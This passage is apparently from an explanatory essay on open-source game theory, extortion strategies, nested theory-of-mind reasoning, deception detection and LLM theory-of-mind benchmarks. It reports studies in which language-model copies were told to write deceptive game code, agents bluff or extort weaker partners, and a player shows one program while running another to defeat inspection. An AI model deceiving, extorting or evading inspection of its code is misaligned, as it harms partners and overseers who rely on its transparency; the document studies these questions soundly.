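The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove, about some statement, that if the statement has a proof then it is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. Let C be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". The argument runs as follows:

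1. If C has a proof, then C is true, because each program will find the proof and cooperate. This follows from the code alone.
2. Logicians know how to construct a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, then C is true."
3. Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that L has a proof. Combining this with what L says gives a proof of C. By step 1, C is then true.
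4. Step 3 has shown that if L has a proof, C is true. But that is exactly what L says, so the reasoning so far is a proof of L.
5. Since L has a proof, C has one too, by step 3. Both programs find it and cooperate.

L refers to itself, so the endless chain of proofs about proofs never has to be written out. The two programs can use different programming languages and even somewhat different axioms.

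Gauthier's critics had noticed that if two players each cooperate exactly when the other will, mutual defection fits the rule as well as mutual cooperation does. FairBot avoids this ambiguity by cooperating only if it finds a *proof* that its partner will cooperate. Two copies of a program that instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect end up defecting, even though their rule sounds more generous. The argument that two FairBots cooperate, with the two moves exchanged, shows that each copy finds a proof of the other's defection. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt FairBot's stricter rule.

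FairBot also cannot be exploited. It cooperates only when it has a proof that its partner will cooperate, and if the axioms prove only true statements, the partner will. So FairBot never gets the payoff of 0.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but FairBot doesn't need one, because it defects when its search fails. It therefore also defects against partners that would have cooperated but whose code is too tangled for it to find a proof. Critch and colleagues see this as an incentive to write readable programs. The search can also take far too long, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that a program could try a known proof first, such as the one above, and finish almost at once.

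### Cooperating by simulation

A program could instead simulate its partner to see what the partner does. If both programs do this, each simulation contains another and they never finish. In 2019 the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this by cooperating, with some small probability, without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates how its partner would respond to it and does the same.

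Suppose the probability is 5 per cent. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program above it copies the one below, so both cooperate. A program that always defects against one of them gets 5 in one case out of 20 and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, well below the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Unlike FairBot, Oesterheld's program can occasionally be exploited, but it doesn't have to search for proofs.

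### Reliance without a goal model

None of these programs describes the goals of its partner or of the person who wrote its partner. Two firms that each want to ruin the other could both submit FairBot, and the programs would cooperate. The code lets each side rely on the other without knowing its motives, just as the refund contract let the buyer of the used car rely on the seller. The results therefore show that reading another agent's code can support cooperation, but they are not evidence that anyone can read its goals. The proof also covers only the move at hand, not what either firm will do after the game.

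Being easy to read doesn't guarantee good treatment either. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and designed PrudentBot to fix it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its partner will cooperate with it and that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but exploits programs that always cooperate. Barasz and colleagues defend this exploitation by saying that nobody feels obliged to repay a cold virus for not mutating into something worse. An agent that wants PrudentBot's cooperation must therefore make its own cooperation depend on what it can foresee about others.

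### Checking the theory by computer

Specialists can misjudge what a program will do even when they wrote it themselves. Critch and two colleagues described a program of a few lines that defects if it can prove that "if I cooperate, my partner defects", and stated that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that with a large enough limit on proof length it defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that the program will defect also proves the statement it is looking for, which makes it defect. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so the program defects whoever its partner is.

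Duclaux and colleagues guarded against such slips by writing the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code runs to about 159,000 lines, most of which AI agents wrote over two months. The work also settles what happens when FairBot, with a limit on proof length, meets the program that cooperates unless it can prove defection. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

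Of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, nine are still undecided. In these, one program makes its move because its search for a proof failed, and the other has to prove that the search failed. Proving that no proof of up to *k* characters exists may take more than *k* characters, and nobody knows how many more. Lewis and Richardson raised a similar difficulty about predictors and avoiders, in which the amount of calculation each side needed depended on how much the other did.

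### Partial transparency

Real agents rarely see each other's complete code, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only a *belief* about their partner, a probability for each of eight known programs. The belief gives most weight to programs that resemble the real partner. In one set of experiments, two programs counted as similar if they made the same moves against most opponents, and in another if their code had a similar structure.

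The researchers measured transparency as the average share of the initial uncertainty about the partner's identity that a signal removes. At 0 a program learns nothing, and at 1 it knows exactly which program it faces. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is three bits, so at a transparency of 0.48 a signal removes about 1.4 bits on average. Each program also has a level of *caution*. At a caution of 0.8, it cooperates only if it believes there is at least an 80 per cent chance that its partner is one it would cooperate with if it were certain of the partner's identity.

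The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. For each level of caution, the table gives the lowest transparency at which the researchers found an equilibrium with full cooperation.

| Caution | Signals based on behaviour | Signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

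Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so the researchers also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every population ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. The switch was also abrupt at the other thresholds, except in a few narrow ranges below them where populations cycled without settling and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

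These figures depend on the set-up. Every player knows the list of eight programs, but a real partner might be running one that nobody has thought of. The researchers also had to assume an answer for the undecided pairings. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but not above a single threshold. The adapted FairBot can also be exploited when it has only a belief about its partner, because the partner may not be one of the programs it had reason to trust.

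Duclaux and colleagues proved that transparency achieves nothing if each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other side but makes a different move. The only equilibrium outcomes without randomisation are then those of the ordinary game, such as mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A shop owner would be in this position if she could read everything in her assistant's mind except his plans for the night she is away.

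### Unreadable code and switched code

The theorem also applies to a player that shows one program and runs another. Barasz and colleagues called the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most obviously artificial part of their set-up. Inspecting the partner's hardware might help. An inspector could confirm from a log that the promised program ran, but to rule out other programs running beside it, the inspector would also need to know how much computing power the partner has and account for all of it.

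A second objection is that the most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. Joey Marcellino argued in a short post on LessWrong that formal methods may not work on such "source code", and that proofs about it may take too much computation. One reader replied that superintelligences may eventually not be neural networks.

A better reply, which also works for neural networks, is that an agent nobody can read could write a short program that anybody can read, and let that program make the decision. Its partner would then have to check only that program, not the agent itself. For example, two trading systems might each deposit money in an account controlled by a machine that both had inspected, and have simple programs on that machine decide who gets paid.

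This seems enough to answer the objection when the agents can specify the whole exchange in advance. It wouldn't help much with a promise to behave well for years in situations that nobody can list, because a program covering all of them might be as hard to read as the agent itself. The agent must also give up control. A trading system that could empty the account by another route could still cheat after showing its partner an honest representative.

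### Language models as authors and readers

Until recently, people had to write these programs, and reading an opponent's code did not always help the programs. In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong in which each program received its opponent's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that attempts to analyse opponents went so badly that the top three finishers were programs that ignored the code and played at random. A tournament the next year gave programs a safe way to simulate opponents instead.

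Language models can now both write and read such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had to say whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6 per cent correct. It still got 84.2 per cent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. The models had more trouble classifying programs that made random choices.

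A reader this good would be useful in the earlier trust game. If it judged both honest and dishonest partners correctly 88 per cent of the time, the modeller could profitably rely on anyone the reader judged honest, as long as more than about 6 per cent of partners were honest. But people had written the 239 strategies to play well, not to fool a reader. A cheat would look for code that readers misjudge, and could fool them far more than 12 per cent of the time.

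Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs that played against each other. Over ten rounds of revision, each copy saw its opponent's previous program before writing its next one, and the new program could read the opponent's current code while playing. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

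Only the deceptive copies often wrote code designed to mislead, yet they did not score much better than their opponents. They exploited the cooperative copies, but only moderately. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs soon became simpler and resembled tit for tat. They inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when they relied on the record of play instead. Each game lasted ten moves, so a program could punish defection without having foreseen it. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the single-round game that FairBot was built for.

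The researchers then used the average payoffs to calculate which type would spread in a large population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain payoff-maximisers displaced both other types.

### Strategies in ordinary language

In Glass's tournament, each strategy is a short document written in English instead of code, and all the players can read it. One player, the *dictator*, either splits 60 units equally with the other or keeps them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

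Money is worth less to a player the more they already have, so half the sum is worth 3.43 and all of it 4.11. A dictator who shares loses 0.68, and the recipient gains five times as much. The best strategy was Mirror, which shares exactly when the recipient would share with it. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. These results favour conditional cooperation in a game where the dictator loses little by sharing. If each extra unit were worth as much as the last, sharing would create no gain for the pair, and in Glass's analysis the advantage of cooperating disappears.

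Two copies of Mirror face the same circularity as two FairBots, but have no proof to resolve it. Their rule is equally consistent with sharing and taking. The judge chose sharing because it considered strategies like tit for tat cooperative in spirit, so the cooperation came from both the documents and the judge's interpretation. That interpretation was fairly stable, since two other models agreed with the judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

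The documents could not misrepresent the strategies, because the judge applied them as written. Even so, some well-meaning strategies failed to cooperate. Cooperation Coalition does not share with unconditional sharers, because their generosity benefits selfish strategies. Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an unconditional sharer. Both share with Mirror and take from selfish strategies, but they do not cooperate with each other, because each penalizes the way the other treats unconditional sharers. Although they can read each other's rules in full, they get 4.11 each over two rounds instead of the 6.87 they would have got by sharing.

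## Deeper reasoners against shallower ones, 2012 to 2026

All the players in Glass's tournament could read each other's strategies, but often one side understands the game, or the other player, much better. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that some simple strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can force an unequal split on the other side. Game theorists had generally assumed that better understanding could not give a player much power in this game, because no such strategy seemed to exist.

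### Enforcing an unequal split

Call the players X and Y, and let s_X and s_Y be their average payoffs over a very long game. X can choose a strategy that guarantees

s_X − P = k(s_Y − P),

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and k is a number above 1 that X picks. With P = 1 and k = 3, X's gain above 1 is three times Y's, whatever Y does. Press and Dyson called this *extortion*.

X needs to remember only the previous round. It starts from the rule "repeat your last move", so it cooperates with probability 1 after cooperating and 0 after defecting. It then subtracts three times Y's gain above 1 in the last round from X's own gain above 1, and adds 1/26 of the result to that probability.

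| Last round | X's gain − 3 × Y's gain | Probability that X now cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, X switches from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, so the adjustments must cancel out on average. Each adjustment is proportional to X's gain minus three times Y's, so X's average gain must be three times Y's, as X wanted. This holds whatever strategy Y uses. Press and Dyson also proved that Y can't avoid this by remembering more of the game than X does.

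Y can still affect how much both of them get:

| Y's strategy | Y's average | X's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin each round | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |

If Y keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own score, it therefore ends up cooperating in every round. Press and Dyson found this result in every numerical trial but did not prove that small adjustments always lead to it. A larger k raises X's score, up to a limit of about 4.33, but leaves Y's score so close to 1 that Y has hardly any reason to cooperate.

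X needs to know only that Y will pursue a higher payoff, and does not have to predict Y's moves. Y's understanding of X matters more, because a Y with a theory of mind realises that X chose this strategy and could change it. Y can then defect, lowering both players' payoffs, until X offers better terms. Press and Dyson compared this to the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

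Defecting in protest helps Y only if X is paying attention. If X has fixed its strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", Y still does best by cooperating. An X that can't respond to Y is therefore in a stronger bargaining position than one that can. Experiments with people fit this. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that when people knew they were playing a computer and the game went on long enough, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. It also reports that more than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

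### Extortion in populations

Extortioners do badly against each other. If each of two players must gain three times as much above 1 as the other, both get 1. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found that *generous* strategies displace extortionate ones in a population whose members copy successful strategies. A generous player also enforces a fixed relation between the two scores, but unless both players get the full payoff for mutual cooperation, the generous player falls further short of it than its partner.

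For example, suppose a generous player makes sure that its partner falls short of 3 by 0.6 times as much as it does itself. Combining this relation with the extortioner's gives the following averages:

| | Partner is generous | Partner is extortionate |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous player gets** | 3 | 1.33 |
| **Extortioner gets** | 2 | 1 |

An extortioner beats a generous player in every match, 2 to 1.33. But generous players score more on average than extortioners, whichever kind of partner is more common.

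A player that hardly punishes defection invites it, so generosity can go too far. Stewart and Plotkin used a simpler version of the payoffs and assumed that higher scores only slightly helped a strategy spread. They found that in a population of N players, a generous strategy of this type can hold out against every other strategy if its partner's shortfall is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) times its own, or about half in a large population. In simulations with 100 players, populations that began with extortion moved to generosity. When any strategy with a one-round memory could appear, populations spent more than 100 times as long near these robust generous strategies as chance would predict. Extortion did well only in very small populations.

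This result depends on extortioners playing each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) also concludes that extortion cannot be the final outcome of evolution, though it can help cooperation get started. But it makes an exception for a host species and the organisms living inside it, because the two belong to separate populations and extortionate hosts never play each other. One strong agent that deals with many weaker ones would be in a similar position to the host.

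### Models inside models

X's strategy takes no account of what Y thinks. Other agents gain an advantage by modelling their opponent's reasoning, including its reasoning about them. An agent's *depth of reasoning* is the number of nested steps of the form "I think that you think" that it can carry out. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, illustrate the levels with rock-paper-scissors:

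- A level-0 agent predicts its opponent from past moves alone. If the opponent has mostly played paper, the agent plays scissors.
- A level-1 agent puts itself in the opponent's place. If the agent has mostly played paper, it expects the opponent to answer with scissors, so it plays rock.
- A level-2 agent considers that the opponent may be putting itself in the agent's place. If the opponent has mostly played paper, it will expect the agent to play scissors and will play rock, so the agent plays paper.

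An agent of this kind can't represent an opponent deeper than itself. A level-2 agent contains a model of a level-1 opponent, which contains a model of a level-0 agent. To represent a level-3 opponent, it would need a model that contained a complete level-2 agent. That inner agent would be a copy of itself, including the model it was trying to build, so each copy would need another copy inside it, without end. Agents built differently can avoid this regress. Two FairBots reason about each other through a proof that refers to itself, and agents with a reflective oracle can include equally powerful agents in their beliefs.

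An agent may still suspect that its opponent reasons more deeply than it does. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, describe a game in which each player names a whole number from 11 to 20 and receives that many tokens. A player who names one less than the other gets at least 20 extra tokens. Someone who doesn't think about the other player names 20. One step of reasoning leads to 19, two steps to 18 and three to 17. A player who can reason three steps will name 18 if she thinks her opponent stops after one. If she thinks her opponent can reason further than she can, she names 17, because she can't reason past three steps.

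In Alaoui and Penta's model, how many steps a player reasons depends on what another step is worth and how much effort it takes. In their experiment, people played as if they had reasoned further when more money was at stake and when they believed their opponents were more sophisticated. A modeller that measured a target's depth of reasoning in a low-stakes game could therefore underestimate it when the target had more to gain.

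### What another level gains

De Weerd and colleagues simulated matches of 20 consecutive games between agents at neighbouring levels, and averaged the results of 500 matches for each pair of learning speeds. Level-1 agents beat level-0 agents unless they learned very slowly, and level-2 agents beat level-1 agents by slightly less. Level-3 agents had only a small advantage over level-2 agents. Level-4 agents had no advantage over level-3 agents, and whichever of the two learned faster usually won.

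Returns also fell sharply after level 2 in a version of rock-paper-scissors with five moves, each beaten by exactly one other. The researchers tested this version because the original game allows only three different predictions, so the extra levels might have had nothing new to predict. Returns fell in the same way in two further games, one of which involved planning bids over several rounds. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, also found diminishing returns above level 2 when agents traded with each other.

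In these games, being several levels deeper than an opponent also helped about as much as being one level deeper. A much deeper agent might still gain a larger advantage by learning faster or having more data. The shallower agent can protect itself by playing at random, though it then gives up any chance of exploiting a weaker opponent.

### Suspicion of honest partners

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, found that deeper reasoning can even do harm. They simulated a 12-round ultimatum game in which a sender offers part of one unit of money each round and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. The simplest senders, at level −1, have no model of the receiver. Some make random offers. Others start near zero, raise their offer after a rejection, up to some limit, and lower it after an acceptance.

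A level-0 receiver tries to work out which of these simple senders it faces. It rejects low offers from a reactive sender until they improve, but accepts whatever a random sender offers, because rejection would achieve nothing. A level-1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with an offer of 0.1 to 0.4, which a reactive sender would be very unlikely to make, and then offers the bare minimum for the rest of the game. The receiver is Bayesian, but the types it considers do not include the sender's real one, so its beliefs lack the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer required.

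A level-2 receiver sees through this trick and responds by rejecting low offers as if it were harder to satisfy than it is, which leads the sender to raise them. But the level-2 receiver does worse when the sender is simple. It took an average of five rounds to recognise a random sender, compared with two for the level-0 receiver. It also mistook reactive senders for random ones, because their low opening offers did not match what it expected from a level-1 deceiver, and so it accepted those offers. A single rejection would have shown that the sender was reactive, but the receiver saw no point in rejecting offers from a sender it believed was random.

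Alon and colleagues suggest that paranoia in people may come from too much strategic reasoning about others rather than too little. Their simulations offer a possible mechanism but no evidence from patients. The losses also depend on a rigid assumption that the sender is always either random or exactly one level below the receiver. De Weerd and colleagues' agents also keep simpler models and return to them when these predict better, so the danger may lie in being unable to stop reasoning deeply rather than in the ability to do so.

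### Noticing deception without understanding it

The level-0 receiver can't represent the sender that is cheating it, but it might still notice that something is wrong. Alon's *ℵ-IPOMDP*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in February 2026, builds on this idea. An IPOMDP is a standard mathematical model of agents with nested beliefs, and the Hebrew letter ℵ (aleph) marks the opponents that such an agent cannot model. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, an earlier version by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), describes the method in detail.

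Suppose a sender offers 0.3 once and then 0.1 eleven times. A sender choosing at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 is as likely to produce this sequence as any other, so Bayes' rule gives the receiver no reason to doubt that the sender is random. But the offers add up to only 1.4, while random offers would average a total of 6. A random sender would total 1.4 or less only about three times in a million.

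The ℵ mechanism looks for this kind of mismatch with two tests, which it applies to every type of opponent the agent can model:

- The first asks whether the opponent's moves are typical of that type. If the moves don't depend on each other, the agent compares how often each occurs with how often it should. Otherwise, the agent simulates many sequences of moves by that type and compresses them with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. A sequence that compresses much more or much less than the simulated ones fails. Eleven identical offers compress unusually well.
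- The second asks whether the agent's total reward so far falls within the range it would expect from that type.

If a type fails either test, the agent rules it out for the rest of the game. Once the agent has ruled out every type, it concludes that its opponent is outside its model and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, this policy rejects every further offer, so both sides get nothing.

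Rejecting 0.1 is a loss for the receiver too, but the threat of doing so can prevent the deception. The level-1 sender can simulate the receiver, including the tests, so it foresees that greed will end its income. The sender uses this same ability to deceive the receiver, and without it the threat would not deter the sender.

Without the mechanism, deceptive senders kept between 40 and 70 per cent more than the receiver expected them to. With it, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent in the main examples. The senders still pretended to be random, but had to make more varied and more generous offers to do it convincingly. Unless the tests were lenient, senders that insisted on keeping at least half the money could no longer do so without triggering the alarm, and gave up on the game.

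The tests also cause false alarms. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of strictness for the two tests, and none was best against every kind of sender. Strict settings often led the receiver to reject a sender that really was random, and some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half. As the paper describes the algorithm, the reward setting in its main examples accepts only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals, so more than half of random senders would fail.

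The second game is *zero-sum*, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The players play 12 rounds of one of two versions, chosen at random. In the case described below, one player, Row, knows which version it is. The other, Column, has to infer it from Row's moves because the payoffs stay hidden until the end. The table gives Row's payoffs.

| Version | Row's move | Column plays left | Column plays middle | Column plays right |
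|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **1** | Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **2** | Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **2** | Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple Row plays top in version 1 and bottom in version 2, so a level-0 Column can work out the version and choose the column where it loses nothing. A level-1 Row in version 1 opens with bottom instead. Column concludes that the game is version 2, plays left and loses 4. Row's lead averaged 7 points a round. A level-2 Column recognises the bluff and plays right, which gains it 2 each time Row plays bottom. Row can't model an opponent that reasons so deeply, so it attributes the unexpected choices to chance and keeps losing.

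With the ℵ mechanism, Row notices that no level-0 Column would play like this. It then chooses the move with the best worst-case outcome, which in version 1 is top. Column's best response is middle, and both get 0. Row stops its losses without working out what Column knew or how the counter-bluff worked. It protects itself by playing safe rather than by threatening a loss to both, because here it can't hurt Column without gaining from it.

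In both games, the weaker agent limits its losses without learning the stronger one's goals. This counts against the claim that an agent must see through deception to avoid being exploited by it. But deterrence in the ultimatum game depends on the receiver being able to veto money that the sender wants, and a weaker party bargaining with a much stronger AI may have no such veto. The method also assumes that any mismatch comes from a difference in depth, but an honest partner with unfamiliar habits could trigger the alarm too. A patient deceiver could pass every test until the last round. Alon, in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, names two open problems: finding the right model of the other agent and choosing how deeply to reason about it.

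### Learners that shape each other

An agent that learns from experience gives others a further way to influence it, because their moves affect what it learns. In 2017 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA. An ordinary learner changes its strategy to do better against its partner's current strategy. A LOLA learner also calculates how its behaviour will affect the partner's next change of strategy, and uses this to steer the partner. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*.

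In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) point out that methods of this type must assume a particular learning rule for the partner, and that this assumption becomes inconsistent if the partner is also trying to shape the agent. Later methods avoided the inconsistency by dividing agents into fast, naive learners and slower ones that observed how the naive ones changed. Weis and colleagues got agents to cooperate without assuming a learning rule or dividing the agents in this way.

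Their agents were small neural networks that played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen simple strategies that based each move only on the previous round. The agents had to infer during the game which kind of partner they had. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two different training methods.

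Weis and colleagues then took the process apart:

1. They trained an agent only against the random simple strategies. It learned to work out its partner's strategy within a game and adapt to it.
2. They froze this agent, so that it could still adapt during a game but no longer changed between games, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion. The frozen agent kept looking for its best response, much like Press and Dyson's Y, and that response was to cooperate on bad terms.
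3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, both within games and from one game to the next, and they ended up cooperating.

Agents that trained only against another learner, without the variety of partners, ended in mutual defection. So did agents that were told about their partner at the start of each game, either the exact strategy of a simple partner or a label identifying another learner. These agents didn't have to work out whom they were facing, so they had less reason to learn to adapt during a game, and a partner could influence them only if they adapted.

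Here, more information about the partner prevented cooperation, the opposite of what the six-step argument implies. The comparison is limited because the label contained no information about what another learner wanted or how it would decide, and the experiment covers only small networks in one game. Cooperation also depended on both agents being able to pressure each other. When only the new agent could keep learning from one game to the next, as in the second step, it continued to extort its partner.

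## How well AI systems model other agents, 2018 to 2026

The extortioners and deceivers in those simulations were programs built or trained for a single game. The six-step argument depends on the broader claim that AI systems get better at modelling other agents as they become more capable in general. Researchers have tested this by asking systems what another agent believes, asking them to predict its next action, and checking whether they use such predictions to play better. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

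### From gridworlds to false-belief tests

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network called ToMnet, which learned to model several kinds of artificial agents from their movements around simple grids. It also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with young children. In the usual story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sally will look in the basket.

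In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that language models did remarkably well on tests of theory of mind, and suggested that the ability might have emerged spontaneously. Critics suspected a "Clever Hans" effect, as *ToMBench* (2024) explains. The horse Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from his questioners, and language models might likewise be relying on patterns in familiar stories. Tomer Ullman supported this suspicion by showing that small changes to a story could make models fail. Later comparisons with people, including one by Strachan and colleagues in 2024, again found that models performed at about human level. But Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, objected that all these tests only required models to answer questions about other agents, not to interact with them.

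### Predicting a move and acting on it

Riemer and colleagues distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. They had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win scored 1 and a loss −1, so random play would average 1 point a round less than the best possible play.

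| Player | Correct predictions | Shortfall per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual shortfall per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 predicted the partner's moves well but played only slightly better than chance. A later model, Llama 3 70B, fell 0.24 points a round short even when it was told the partner's next move. The distilled DeepSeek model, which reasons in writing before it answers, predicted badly but played almost perfectly, except against a partner that reacted to its moves, where it fell 0.91 points a round short. All these models are now old, but the results show that how well a model plays can't be safely inferred from how well it predicts, or the reverse.

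*SimpleToM* (2024) found a similar gap in short everyday stories. For example, a model might correctly say that a shopper doesn't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, but then predict that she will put it back.

Models do poorly partly because they don't use information they already have. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple statistical tools to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the internal activity of three open-weight models. In four out of five tests, the tools were more accurate than the models' own answers. Acting optimally on what the tools found would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) found problems in small card games with both the models' stated beliefs and how they acted on them. The stated beliefs went only 16 to 29 per cent of the way from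 a uniform guess to what the models should have believed about a player following the equilibrium strategy. Their actions went only 5 to 24 per cent of the way from chance to full consistency with those stated beliefs. The second figure may partly reflect a difference in wording, because the question about beliefs described the opponent as unexploitable and the request for a move did not.

AI models' decisions seem to follow their beliefs more closely as the models improve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions about probabilities to predict their decisions. The strongest models came close to deciding by whether their belief passed a fixed threshold, while weaker models' decisions were only loosely related to their beliefs. Predicting a stronger model in a new setting also took less information about that setting. More capable AI systems may therefore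 be easier to model, at least while they have no reason to mislead the modeller.

### Beliefs about beliefs

To keep a secret, an agent has to track what others know. In the word game Decrypto, two partners share secret keywords, and one gives hints that the other should understand but an eavesdropper should not. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, asked models giving the hints to predict the eavesdropper's guess. Nearly all, including the reasoning models o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, expected the eavesdropper to crack the code on almost every turn, although it did so only about 52 per cent of the time. They expected this even on the first turn, when the eavesdropper could only guess at random. The models were relying on knowledge of the keywords that the eavesdropper did not have. Only an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, avoided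 this mistake.

Newer models have also struggled with longer chains of belief. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that existing tests exaggerated how far models could follow such chains. Suppose a question asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched someone move it, the answer is just the cake's new location. In one well-known test, only 3 of the 120 four-belief questions depended on a different event for each belief.

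On questions written by You et al., four models answering directly (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) averaged 73.5 per cent when the question was about one person's belief and 20 per cent when it was about a chain of four. GPT-6 Sol did best, scoring 92 and 32.5 per cent. In a small trial, people got a third of the questions right overall and 6.7 per cent of the chains of four, but they had to answer from memory, while the models had access to the text.

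The models did much better with help. In one method, a model turned each story into a list of who had seen what, and who knew that they had seen it. An ordinary program then looked up the answer. These are GPT-6 Sol's scores on the written narratives:

| Beliefs in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | 94% | 58% | 52% | 42% | 44% |
| List and lookup program | 89% | 70% | 67% | 76% | 90% |

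GPT-6 Sol could evidently extract most of the relevant facts from a story, but it was worse at combining them. A short program can do that step for it.

### Working out an opponent from its moves

Players of a game usually have to infer an opponent's beliefs and strategy from its play, whereas readers of a story are told who saw what. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared people with models from 2025 and earlier in two repeated games. In the first, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that took account of how its own choices would influence the employee. As the employee, GPT-5 earned an average payoff of 0.53 a round, about the same as people's 0.55.

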